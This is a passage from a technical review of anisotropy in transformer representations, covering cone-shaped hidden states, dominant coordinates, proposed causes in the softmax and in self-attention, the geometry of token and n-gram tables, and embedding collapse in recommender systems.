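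Ethayarajh also measured how well a single fixed vector could replace all of a word's hidden states. After an adjustment for the cone, the best single direction explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, in every layer of all three models. A table of precomputed hidden states has the same limit because it stores one row per phrase. Ethayarajh's fixed vectors still beat standard word vectors such as GloVe on many benchmarks.

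### A few outsized coordinates

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for four transformers with 768 coordinates each, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In each transformer, one to three coordinates produced nearly all of the average cosine. The table shows one of the two most anisotropic layers from each transformer, and two sets of fixed word vectors for comparison.

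| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Part due to the top coordinate | Part due to the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors that both have 180 in that coordinate and ordinary values elsewhere have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even if the words are unrelated.

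A dominant coordinate can hold the same large value in every vector, like the shared line in table A of the previous section, or vary widely from token to token, as in table B. Only the second kind determines which pairs look similar, and Timkey and van Schijndel found it in the later layers. When they deleted the top coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they had to delete three coordinates to lower that figure to 23%. In the input layers of three of the four models, deleting five coordinates changed almost nothing.

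These coordinates respond strongly to the first token of the input and to full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. The coordinates also seem to matter little to the predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in each model's last four layers. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate the cosine had a negligible effect on the predicted probabilities. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

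Other researchers found dominant coordinates that a model does need. Parupudi cites work by Kovaleva and colleagues in which removing a few outlier coordinates damaged BERT. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described an extreme version in large language models, which they called massive activations. Single coordinates reach values in the thousands, mostly at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops, and the values hardly depend on the text. Setting them to zero ruins the model's output, but replacing them with their average leaves it almost unchanged, so the model seems to use them as constants. These results are compatible with the negligible effect that Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2, because they intervened only near the end of the network, after most of the computation.

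### Structure inside the cone

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found it surprising that models work so well when most of their vectors are so similar. Looking more locally, they found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces, and they argue that the vectors are isotropic at that scale. A cone can therefore contain groups of vectors that are each well spread around their own centre.

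Whether this holds for every model depends on the measurement. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, split hidden states into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean. This made BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, but not GPT-2, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that using cosines misled Cai and colleagues. GPT-2's centred vectors can have an average cosine near zero and still vary mostly along a few directions, as in table B of the previous section.

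### Rare words and the softmax

The earliest causal account starts at the model's output. To predict the next word, the model takes the inner product of its last hidden state *h* with an output vector *w*<sub>j</sub> for each word *j*, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities *p*<sub>j</sub> that add up to 1. Training then changes each output vector by

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,(y_j-p_j)\,h$$

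where *y*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for all others, and *η* sets the step size. The correct word's vector moves towards *h*, and every other word's vector moves slightly away from it.

A rare word is almost never the correct next word, so nearly all of its updates push its vector away from the current hidden state. A model with 50,000 words starts by giving each a probability of about 1/50,000. If the probabilities stayed there for a million positions of text, a word that occurred once would get one pull at nearly full strength and pushes adding up to about 20 times that. The pushes would mostly cancel if hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, but if they have even a slight shared direction, the pushes add up and the vectors of tens of thousands of rare words drift together in the opposite direction.

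Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found that most learned word vectors end up in a narrow cone, especially with large training sets. Their models use weight tying, in which the output vectors are also the rows of the input table, so when the output vectors drift into the cone, the input table changes too. Adding a penalty against the cone improved both language modelling and translation.

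The same loss can align hidden states as well as word vectors. Suppose the vectors of all rare words have a component of −1 along some direction. Adding 5 to a hidden state's component along that direction divides the unnormalised probability of every rare word by about 150. Rare words are unlikely in nearly every context, so nearly every hidden state gains the same component, which makes the pushes on rare words more consistent. This feedback should be strongest in the last layer, where hidden states are multiplied directly by the output vectors, and this fits the steep rise that Ethayarajh found at the top of GPT-2. It explains the cosine of 0.6 in GPT-2's early and middle layers less well.

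The training algorithm may make this worse. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A rare word's gradients are tiny, so this division makes its updates much larger. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) surveys proposed causes of anisotropy and cites a 2025 paper by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk that attributes it to effects of Adam. Holmström and colleagues suggest that a modified optimiser which suppresses anisotropy would allow a clean test of its effects.

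### Frequent words and the early stages of training

Frequent words get far more updates than rare ones, which affects both the length and direction of their vectors. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors. They also measure how much each vector moves, using saved copies of several models from throughout training except the earliest stage. For each token, they calculated the average input vector across these copies and the average distance from it.

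In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, which predict the next token, the correlation between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency was about −0.5, so frequent tokens tend to stay closer to one place than rare ones. In EuroBERT, which fills in masked tokens, the correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest this is because EuroBERT hides half of its input tokens during training and its training data gives languages more equal weight. They also see a mild trend in the expected direction in the larger model's minimum and maximum distances, but the average correlation of 0.1 has the opposite sign from the one their account predicts. Even in Pythia and SmolLM2, frequency explains only about a quarter of the variation in distance. Some of the effect may reflect the greater length of rare tokens' vectors, since the distances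 are in absolute units.

From this they derive a mechanism by which training can concentrate vectors along a few directions. If the vectors near a frequent token lie on a gently curved surface, a vector that moves a small distance *t* from the centre moves about *t* along the tangent plane, but only about *t*² times a curvature factor away from it. With *t* = 0.1 and a curvature factor near 1, these movements are about 0.1 and 0.01. A matrix that multiplies these vectors receives updates in proportion to its input, so the updates along the tangent directions are about ten times as large. The matrix then depends more on those directions, later updates favour them further, and each layer passes the imbalance on to the next.

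Bernas and colleagues tested this on ten models. For each model, layer and chosen token, they collected activations from the first 30% of training and used the few principal components with the most variance as a stand-in for the flat directions. They then compared the ordinary training gradients along these directions with those along an equal number of orthogonal directions. Early in training, the fitted directions often had at least ten times as much squared gradient per direction. In the larger EuroBERT model, this early ratio was between 11 and 69 at the four points they measured, but by the end of training it had dropped to 1.6 in the last layer. Removing the fitted directions usually made the gradients more isotropic, although late in training it sometimes made them slightly less so.

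This is weaker evidence than the ratios suggest. The gradient of a matrix is a sum of products of an error signal and the input activation. Even if the two were unrelated, the gradient would be largest along the directions where the activations vary most, which are the directions the method picks. The result shows that training updates follow directions that already dominate, as the feedback loop requires, but not that token frequency made those directions dominant. Bernas and colleagues limit their account to early training and small displacements, and say it doesn't explain how the loss later reshapes the vectors.

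### Self-attention

Rare words do not seem to be the whole cause, because models without a large vocabulary also have cones. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested several models that read characters or bytes, and every one had a clear cone in at least one layer. Those that also predict characters or bytes, such as ByT5, seemed to have higher average cosines than models that predict words or word pieces. Every layer of the speech models they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2, and *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) later measured 0.46 in the speech model wav2vec2, with the strongest effect in its last layers. Most of the image transformers they tested also had cones, while most convolutional image networks, which do not use attention, had none.

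Godey and colleagues therefore look for an explanation in attention itself. An attention layer multiplies each token's hidden state by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The score between token *i* and token *j* is the inner product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, and a softmax over all *j* turns the scores into weights. Attention is sharp when a few tokens get nearly all the weight.

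They began with an untrained transformer block. They fed it random vectors, each with the same vector added, and gradually increased the length of that shared vector. The outputs always had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, so even an untrained block makes vectors point slightly more in the same direction. Attention became sharper as the shared vector grew, but the effect was small until the vector was long.

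They then followed queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a re-run of BERT with saved checkpoints. The average query and the average key drifted in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, while attention became sharper throughout the network. Godey and colleagues propose that training favours sharp attention and that the drift helps produce it by making the scores larger.

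Larger scores alone can't do this, because a softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores. Write the query of token *i* as the average query plus a remainder, *q̄* + *q*′<sub>i</sub>, and the key of token *j* as *k̄* + *k*′<sub>j</sub>. Their inner product is

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q'_i\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k'_j+q'_i\cdot k'_j$$

The first two terms, including the product of the two averages that grows in MultiBERT, are the same for every *j*, so they don't affect the attention weights. The third term does affect them, because a long average query magnifies the differences between keys along its direction. It does this equally for every querying token, so tokens throughout the text attend sharply to the same few tokens. This resembles the pattern seen with massive activations, where attention concentrates on the first token and on delimiters. It may also explain why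 hidden states share a direction. If a model's query matrix has no separate bias term, its average query is the matrix times the average hidden state, so the average query can only be long if the hidden states have a sizeable mean.

Results from several models show that attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cone. ELMo has no self-attention, yet Ethayarajh found cones in its upper layers. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state, can have an even narrower cone. In *Lost in State Space* (2026), a Mamba model's final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, from cats to quantum mechanics, had an average cosine of 0.9999. The model's average outputs for the same sentences had an average cosine of 0.45, so the extreme cone in this model is in the state. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the cosine varied very little between pairs.

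Machina and Mercer replied to Godey and colleagues in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), showing that the larger Pythia models lack the cone. Godey and colleagues had themselves found no cone in MiT, one of the image transformers they tested. They acknowledge that they only correlated the factors and did not prove that sharp attention requires a cone. The evidence supports a weaker claim than their title makes, namely that attention is one of several mechanisms that can benefit from a shared direction, and that training often finds one.

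A high mean cosine always means that the vectors share a direction, as the exact formula in the previous section shows. Godey and colleagues also conclude that a shared drift doesn't always explain the cone, because in some speech and character models a layer's average cosine was not correlated with the length of its average vector. The missing correlation shows only that raw vector lengths vary between layers for other reasons.

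### Current models

The 2019 finding still holds for many recent models. Using sentences in ten languages, Holmström and colleagues calculated the average cosine between random hidden states in 21 base models from five families and counted the principal components needed to cover 98% of the variance. At the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, the average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99, well above the 0.6 that Ethayarajh found in the middle of GPT-2. The transfer score in the last column is the model's average accuracy on five tasks in other languages after fine-tuning only on English.

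| Model | Mean cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.65 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 0.44 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.41 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean cosine, but OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions and Qwen3's lies almost entirely along two.

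A few very long vectors can dominate the total variance, so two components can hold 98% of it even when most tokens vary mainly in other directions. For example, if one token in fifty has a value of 2,000 in one coordinate and the other vectors have a length of 40, that is enough to produce the 98% figure. Massive activations are of about this size, so figures like Qwen3's may reflect a handful of tokens more than the typical one. Repeating the measurement without the first token and the delimiters would help to show whether they do.

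The concentration can appear abruptly. Holmström and colleagues scored how much languages mix, and the score was high only in models where two components held 98% of the variance. In BLOOM-1b1, the score jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. The smaller BLOOM-560M never made this jump during pretraining, but a version fine-tuned to follow instructions has the same concentration of variance in a band of ten layers. A slow drift of rare words does not obviously explain such a sudden change, or one that starts after pretraining.

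Training for a different purpose can also remove the concentration. Parupudi tested 19 encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, and counted a model as crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Eight of the nine plain language models were crowded, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but only one of the ten models trained to give similar sentences a high cosine was. Two of those ten are built on Mistral-7B, and only one of the two was crowded. This measure doesn't show whether the vectors form a cone, because a coordinate with the same large value in every vector has no variance.

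### Defect or useful structure?

Gao and colleagues called the cone a degeneration because it limits what word vectors can represent, and the gains from their penalty support this view. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) goes further and attributes the dull, repetitive text that language models sometimes produce to anisotropic token vectors. It introduces a training method that spreads the vectors out and a matching way of choosing words, which together greatly reduced the problem. However, a cone alone is not enough to cause repetition, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 write fluently with average cosines of 0.99. The cone may have harmed the small models of that time, or it may have accompanied some other weakness.

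The best-supported complaint about anisotropy is that it hides information in the vectors when they are compared by cosine similarity. Earlier work had concluded that the last layers of BERT and GPT-2 represented word meaning poorly, because cosines between their vectors barely matched human judgements of similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every coordinate to the same mean and variance, the last layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones. Godey and colleagues also cite studies in which removing anisotropy from the output vectors improved the separation of word senses. These corrections help people who compare vectors by angle, which a language model need not do with its own hidden states.

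Anisotropy may help a model classify. A model often has to sort contexts into groups, for example by whether the next word is a noun or a verb. If it places the two groups far apart along one line, a single threshold separates them, and most of the variance then lies along that line. Table B in the previous section has this form. A linear classifier could separate its rows perfectly into two groups, so its low effective rank of 2.8 is not necessarily a fault. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that strict isotropy, as IsoScore measures it, rules out clusters and therefore conflicts with linear classification.

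Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have equal variance along both axes and an IsoScore of 1. Clustering does conflict with isotropy when there are far fewer groups than coordinates. But a model that predicts tens of thousands of words can spread its groups over many directions, so the need to classify explains only some of the concentration.

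A second argument is that concentration is a useful form of compression. Bernas and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may be a natural regularisation, making a model with far too many parameters behave like a smaller one and so generalise better. They cite findings that fine-tuning succeeds within low-dimensional subspaces of a model's weights, but this is not direct evidence about hidden states. Rudman and Eickhoff provide more direct support, finding that keeping or increasing anisotropy during fine-tuning often improved results. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) adds that hidden states are locally isotropic, which suggests that lying in a narrow cone need not reduce what they can express.

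The table of current models adds only weak support for the argument. The models with the best transfer are also the most concentrated, but their better transfer could easily come from more training data. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens and SmolLM3 on 11 trillion, compared with 180 billion for OPT. Holmström and colleagues conclude only that anisotropy spoils some measurements and does not by itself harm transfer.

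They also trained linear classifiers at each layer to guess which of the ten languages a hidden state came from. In the layers where languages overlapped most, a classifier given only the principal components with 98% of the variance did no better than chance, while one given only the remaining 2% was right 96–99% of the time. If the dominant directions were a compressed summary of the text, one would expect them to encode something as basic as its language, unless the model had separated language from meaning. When two components hold 98% of the variance, the participation ratio is at most about 2.1, but in these layers the remaining directions, which barely affect that ratio, still encode the language of nearly every token.

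## Do learned token and n-gram tables have the same shape as hidden states?

Learned token and n-gram tables mostly do not have the same shape as hidden states. Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 between hidden states of Qwen3-8B, but random pairs of rows in the same model's token table average 0.017. In most large language models, the rows of the token table are nearly at right angles to each other. The n-gram tables that researchers have examined are also much closer to an even spread than to a narrow cone. However, the token tables of many small language models do form a cone, and the tables of recommender systems often use very few directions.

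### The mean row of GPT-OSS-120B

*Kronecker Embeddings* compares the token tables of six models with between 135 million and 671 billion parameters. The mean row has a length of 21.99 in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, 2.18 in SmolLM2-135M, and at most 0.35 in the other four. Leaving SmolLM2 aside, the paper describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model.

Comparing the lengths of mean rows is misleading because those lengths depend on the scale of the whole table. Multiplying every number in a table by 100 makes the mean row 100 times as long but leaves the angles between rows unchanged. Gemma models also multiply each row by a constant after fetching it (about 34 for Gemma-3-1B), so the first layer receives rows of a different length from those stored in the table.

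Whether the rows form a cone depends on how long the mean row is relative to a typical row. If the rows are roughly equal in length, that ratio is the square root of the mean cosine, by the formula given earlier. The paper reports the mean cosine before centring, so we can calculate both the ratio and the typical row length.

| Token table | Length of mean row | Mean cosine | Mean row as a fraction of a typical row | Implied length of a typical row |
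|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B is fourth of the six on this measure. Its mean row is long because its rows are generally long. The estimate of 98 fits the row lengths in a separate analysis, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025), which found that the longest rows for English tokens, such as " accordingly" and " code", have lengths of almost 250. About 936 rows have lengths near 2, and most of these belong to reserved tokens and unusual bytes that probably never occurred in training.

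Row norms therefore vary widely across the table, and they do not follow token frequency in any simple way. Very common tokens such as "The" have some of the largest norms, the reverse of the pattern that Bernas and colleagues cite from earlier models. But fragments of gambling and adult websites, which the model must have seen rarely, if at all, also have large norms. A row with norm 247 contributes about 15,000 times as much to the covariance as a row with norm 2, so an effective rank computed from the unscaled rows would mostly describe the rows with large norms.

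### Rows nearly at right angles

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaCO*, measured the angles between vectors in eight token tables. Their language model generates text by gradually removing noise from token vectors, so they needed to know how easily noise turns one token into another. For each table they sampled 4,096 tokens and compared each one with every other ordinary token, without centring the vectors. The mean cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030 in all eight, and over 94% of pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

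Their figures also give a floor for the effective rank. If rows scaled to length 1 have pairwise cosines with mean *ā* and standard deviation *s*, then after centring

$$\text{participation ratio}\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\bar a)^2}{s^2}$$

The table shows the results for four of the five models with 4,096 coordinates, alongside the values random rows would give. The fifth, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, has almost the same figures as Qwen3-8B.

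| Token table | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Participation ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.34 | 2,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.23 | 2,100 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.35 | 1,400 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.43 | 550 |
| Random rows | 0 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 4,096 |

In the layer that Holmström and colleagues measured, Qwen3-8B's hidden states had a participation ratio of at most about 2.1, roughly a thousandth of the token table's. The two measurements differ somewhat, because the hidden-state figure weights tokens by frequency and may reflect a few very long vectors, while the token-table figure counts each row once, at length 1. Weighting the table's rows by frequency could show a stronger cone, but nearly all the common tokens would need almost parallel rows for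 it to reach 0.99.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, scores 45 token tables by their mean cosine plus two standard deviations. For the models in both studies, Guha's scores closely match those calculated from Jia and colleagues' figures, with 0.0597 against 0.0596 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0554 against 0.0553 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Guha hypothesizes that the token table is a guide to the geometry of a model's whole latent space, because hidden states and token rows share the same coordinates. Qwen3-8B is evidence against this. Its token rows are almost orthogonal to one another when they enter the model, but its hidden states are almost parallel some layers later.

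A standard bound for random vectors does not support Guha's second claim, that training packs token rows far more tightly than chance allows. Guha notes that the bound permits only about 277 near-orthogonal directions at Llama 2 7B's score of 0.0645, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But the bound limits the largest cosine among all pairs, whereas the score is a typical value that many pairs exceed. Random rows with 4,096 coordinates would score about 0.031 however many there were, yet the bound permits fewer than four directions at that score. The nearest-neighbour cosines in the table above show that trained rows are less evenly spread than random ones.

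### What the close neighbours are

A nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.23 to 0.43 against a random baseline of 0.07 means that most rows have at least one similar row. *Kronecker Embeddings* examines these neighbours for 20 probe words, using centred rows. In DeepSeek-V3, the five rows nearest to "run" were all the same word with different capitalisation, a leading space or a punctuation mark, and did not include "running" or "runner". In the two word families that gave clean results, about two thirds of the top five neighbours across all six models were such variants.

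Confusing "run" with "Run" would do little harm in most contexts, so a high nearest-neighbour cosine is less of a concern in a token table than it would be among stored documents. Engram merges such variants before it forms phrases.

Rows also have few close neighbours. In the eight tables that Jia and colleagues measured, a row had on average between 0.4 and 12 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3, depending on the table, and at most 1.4 with a cosine above 0.5. The highest figures all came from Moonlight-16B, where one row in a hundred had a neighbour with a cosine of 0.81 or higher.

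Jia and colleagues tested how distinguishable the rows are by adding random noise to a row and checking whether the original token was still the best match by cosine among about 130,000. In Nemotron's table, the noise had to be 14.2 times as long as the row before the right token was no longer the best match half the time, close to the 14.4 that their formula gives for perfectly orthogonal rows. The noise can be this long because random noise in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along any given row. Even its largest component along any of the 130,000 other rows is only about 4.4 times that.

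They also derive how a cone would reduce this tolerance. If all rows share a component that gives them an average cosine of *ρ*, the tolerance is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). For *ρ* = 0.03, it falls by 1.5%. For *ρ* = 0.99, which is typical of hidden states in recent models, a tolerance of 14.4 would fall to 1.4.

### Tied and untied tables

Of the 45 tables Guha scored, 31 score below 0.1 and 14 score above 0.2, with none in between. Nearly all the high-scoring tables are tied to the model's output vectors.

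Small models are more often tied than large ones, so size could be the cause. Comparing tables with the same number of coordinates helps separate the effect of size from that of tying.

| Coordinates | Tied tables | Untied tables |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Llama 3.2 1B: 0.28; Qwen 2.5 3B: 0.21 | TinyLlama 1.1B: 0.06; Qwen 3 30B: 0.06 |
| 3,072 | Llama 3.2 3B: 0.29; Gemma 7B: 0.999 | Phi 3 mini: 0.06; MiniMax M2: 0.08 |

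TinyLlama is the most useful comparison because it is about as small as Llama 3.2 1B but has a spread-out table. Tying alone doesn't produce a high score, since the three largest Gemma models are tied and score below 0.1. A high score doesn't require tying either. Both GPT-OSS models score above 0.2, and OpenAI released them with separate output matrices, although *Kronecker Embeddings* lists the larger one as tied. GPT-OSS-120B has a mean cosine of only 0.05, so its score of 0.23 implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly five times that of random rows. Its high score comes mainly from some pairs of rows being much closer together, or further apart, than chance would produce, rather than from the rows forming a cone.

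The output side of the model probably explains most of the difference. The prediction loss changes a row in a separate input table only when that row's token appears in the text, but rows in a tied table also receive the softmax gradients that push rare words into a cone. *Kronecker Embeddings* cites a 2026 paper by Lopardo and colleagues, which found that a tied matrix resembles the output matrices of comparable untied models more than their input tables, apparently because the output gradient dominates early in training.

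SmolLM2's token table has a mean cosine of 0.45. This similarity must have developed during training on two trillion tokens, because a token table normally starts from random rows, whose average cosine is about zero. It is therefore unlikely to result from limited training, as *Kronecker Embeddings* proposes when it suggests that the table has not yet learned to tell its tokens apart.

### One row per token in every layer

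A model can also keep a token table inside each layer. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, did this in models with 350 million and one billion parameters. In the feed-forward block of an ordinary layer, one matrix turns the hidden state into a long intermediate vector, a second computes a gate for each of its coordinates, and a third converts the gated vector into the output. STEM replaces the first matrix with a table, so that the intermediate vector is a row *u*<sub>t</sub> fetched by the current token *t*:

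$$y=W_{\text{down}}\,(g\odot u_t)$$

Here *g* is the gate, which still depends on the context, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates.

After training, the rows of STEM's tables had much lower pairwise cosines than the intermediate vectors of an ordinary feed-forward block. Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that this reduces interference between tokens and so lets the layer store more facts. Since the token determines the row, interference cannot mean fetching the wrong one. It arises in *W*<sub>down</sub>, which all tokens share. Suppose training changes this matrix so that token *s* produces some extra output *δ*. The smallest change that does so also adds to the output of another token *t* an amount

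$$\delta\times\frac{a_s\cdot a_t}{\lVert a_s\rVert^2}$$

where *a*<sub>s</sub> and *a*<sub>t</sub> are the two gated rows. If they have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9, token *t* receives 90% of a change meant for *s*. With a cosine of 0.02, it receives 2%.

The comparison does not show that training caused the wide angles, though the argument is otherwise sound. An ordinary block computes its intermediate vectors from hidden states, so a direction that all hidden states share will usually reappear in them. Rows that start out random are almost orthogonal before training begins, and each changes only when its own token occurs. Sadhukhan and colleagues, who present the link between angles and storage as a hypothesis, found gains of about 9–10% over an ordinary model on two knowledge-heavy benchmarks. But a STEM table for the larger model has around a billion values per layer, so the added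 capacity could explain the gains regardless of the angles between rows.

### The phrase tables in deployed models

*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* examines the phrase tables of three released models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (768 million rows), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (320 million) and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite (123 million). For the two-token phrase tables, the paper fits 16 directions to frequently read rows, then measures how much of the energy (the sum of squared coordinates) of 4,096 other frequently read rows lies along them. If the energy were spread evenly, the 16 directions would hold 16/*d* of it, where *d* is the row length.

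| Table of two-token phrases | Row length | Energy in 16 directions | Even spread | Possible participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, layer 1 | 256 | 19.1% | 6.25% | 44 to 200 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, layer 14 | 256 | 21.1% | 6.25% | 35 to 186 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 160 | 33.3% | 10% | 14 to 100 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 256 | 10.3% | 6.25% | 155 to 249 |

The last column gives the range of participation ratios consistent with each measurement, assuming the fitted directions are the 16 strongest. The ratio is highest if the energy is spread evenly within those 16 directions and evenly among the rest, and lowest if it is spread as unevenly as the measurement allows.

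The fit and the measurement need separate rows because the fit partly follows accidents of the sample. Directions fitted to 4,096 random rows of length 256 would hold roughly 9% of the energy of those same rows, which would make LongCat's 10.3% look like noise. On rows left out of the fit, random data gives 6.25%, so LongCat's table does have some shared structure, though not much.

The other tables have about three times as much energy in the 16 directions as an even spread would give, but between 67% and 81% of their energy is outside those directions. In the Qwen3-8B hidden states, two directions had 98% of the variance.

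The same paper models the individual coordinates as Gaussian and reports that this is approximately true after each row is scaled to a common length. The rows can still share directions, because Gaussian coordinates need not be independent, and a histogram of their values doesn't show how they vary together. In table B from the earlier example, all rows spread along one diagonal line. If each row's position on that line were drawn from a Gaussian instead of decided by a coin flip, every coordinate would be the sum of two Gaussian parts, so its histogram would be Gaussian too. But 90% of the variance would still lie along the line, and the effective rank would still be 2.8.

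Each coordinate in a phrase table is the sum of many small contributions, from several shared directions and from all the phrases that hash to the row. Such sums tend towards a Gaussian whether or not the contributions are aligned. The paper says its Gaussian model does not establish how training produces these statistics, but the model is consistent with the absence of dominant coordinates, which would appear as a few columns with much larger values than the rest. Rotating the rows before compression, which spreads out such columns, made no clear difference.

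These percentages may not hold for the whole table, because the 4,096 rows are the most frequently read ones and make up less than 0.05% of any of the tables. The most common two-token phrases are ones like "of the", which have similar grammatical roles, so their rows may share directions that the row for a rare surname does not. Frequently read rows also receive far more training updates than the rest. If many of the other rows are still close to their random starting values, they would bring the average for the whole table closer to an even spread.

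The read counts come from English web text, so they probably under-represent rows used mainly for Chinese or program code. The measurement also excludes three- and four-token phrases.

The most-read rows are also probably not the most useful ones. When Chen and colleagues emptied DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's memory, the model lost most of its accuracy on questions about obscure people and works, and it seldom reads most of the rows behind those answers. The geometry of those rows could be quite different from that of the most-read ones.

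### Embedding collapse in recommender systems

Recommender systems have used address lookup on a very large scale for longer than language models have. To predict whether someone will click on an advertisement, a model takes categories called fields, such as the user, the advertiser, the device type and the hour. Each field has its own table, and the field's value selects the row. An interaction module then combines the rows, often through pairwise products.

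These tables can become severely low-rank. In 2023, Guo and colleagues named this embedding collapse and proposed that it explains why widening the rows helps recommenders so little. The tables had many singular values near zero, so the extra coordinates stayed almost unused.

They traced the problem to the interaction between fields. A simple model called a factorization machine shows how it can happen. It scores an event by adding up the inner products of all pairs of fetched rows, so training changes the row of field *i* by

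$$\Delta e_i=\eta\,(y-p)\sum_{j\ne i}e_j$$

where *y* is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, *p* is the predicted probability and *η* the step size. Each row moves only along the rows of the other fields. A device-type field with three values has three rows, which span at most three directions whether they have 10 coordinates or 1,000. Every update to an advertiser's row includes one of those three vectors. If most fields are small or already low-rank, the advertiser table gathers its variance in the same few directions, even though it may have millions of rows that could spread out.

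A language model's input table has this problem to a lesser degree. It has one large vocabulary instead of many small fields, and its rows pass through many learned layers before they affect the prediction, so the gradient for a row is not simply a sum of other rows.

Removing the interactions would prevent the collapse, but Guo and colleagues found that models also need them to avoid overfitting. Their remedy, multi-embedding, keeps the interactions but adds sets of tables instead of widening the rows. To make the tables ten times larger, the model uses ten sets of ordinary width, each with its own interaction module, and combines their outputs. Any one set can still collapse, but the sets start from different random values and have different interactions, so they tend to collapse onto different directions, and the model uses more directions as it grows. In their experiments, performance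 kept improving as the number of sets increased.

The more recent *Expand More, Shrink Less* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) follows the rank through the layers after the lookup in RankMixer. This recent recommender design groups the fetched rows into a small number of vectors called tokens. In each block, token mixing cuts every token into segments, exchanges segments between tokens, and adds the result to the original. A separate feed-forward network then processes each token.

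Li and colleagues measure what they call effective rank by the stable rank:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\max_k\sigma_k^2}$$

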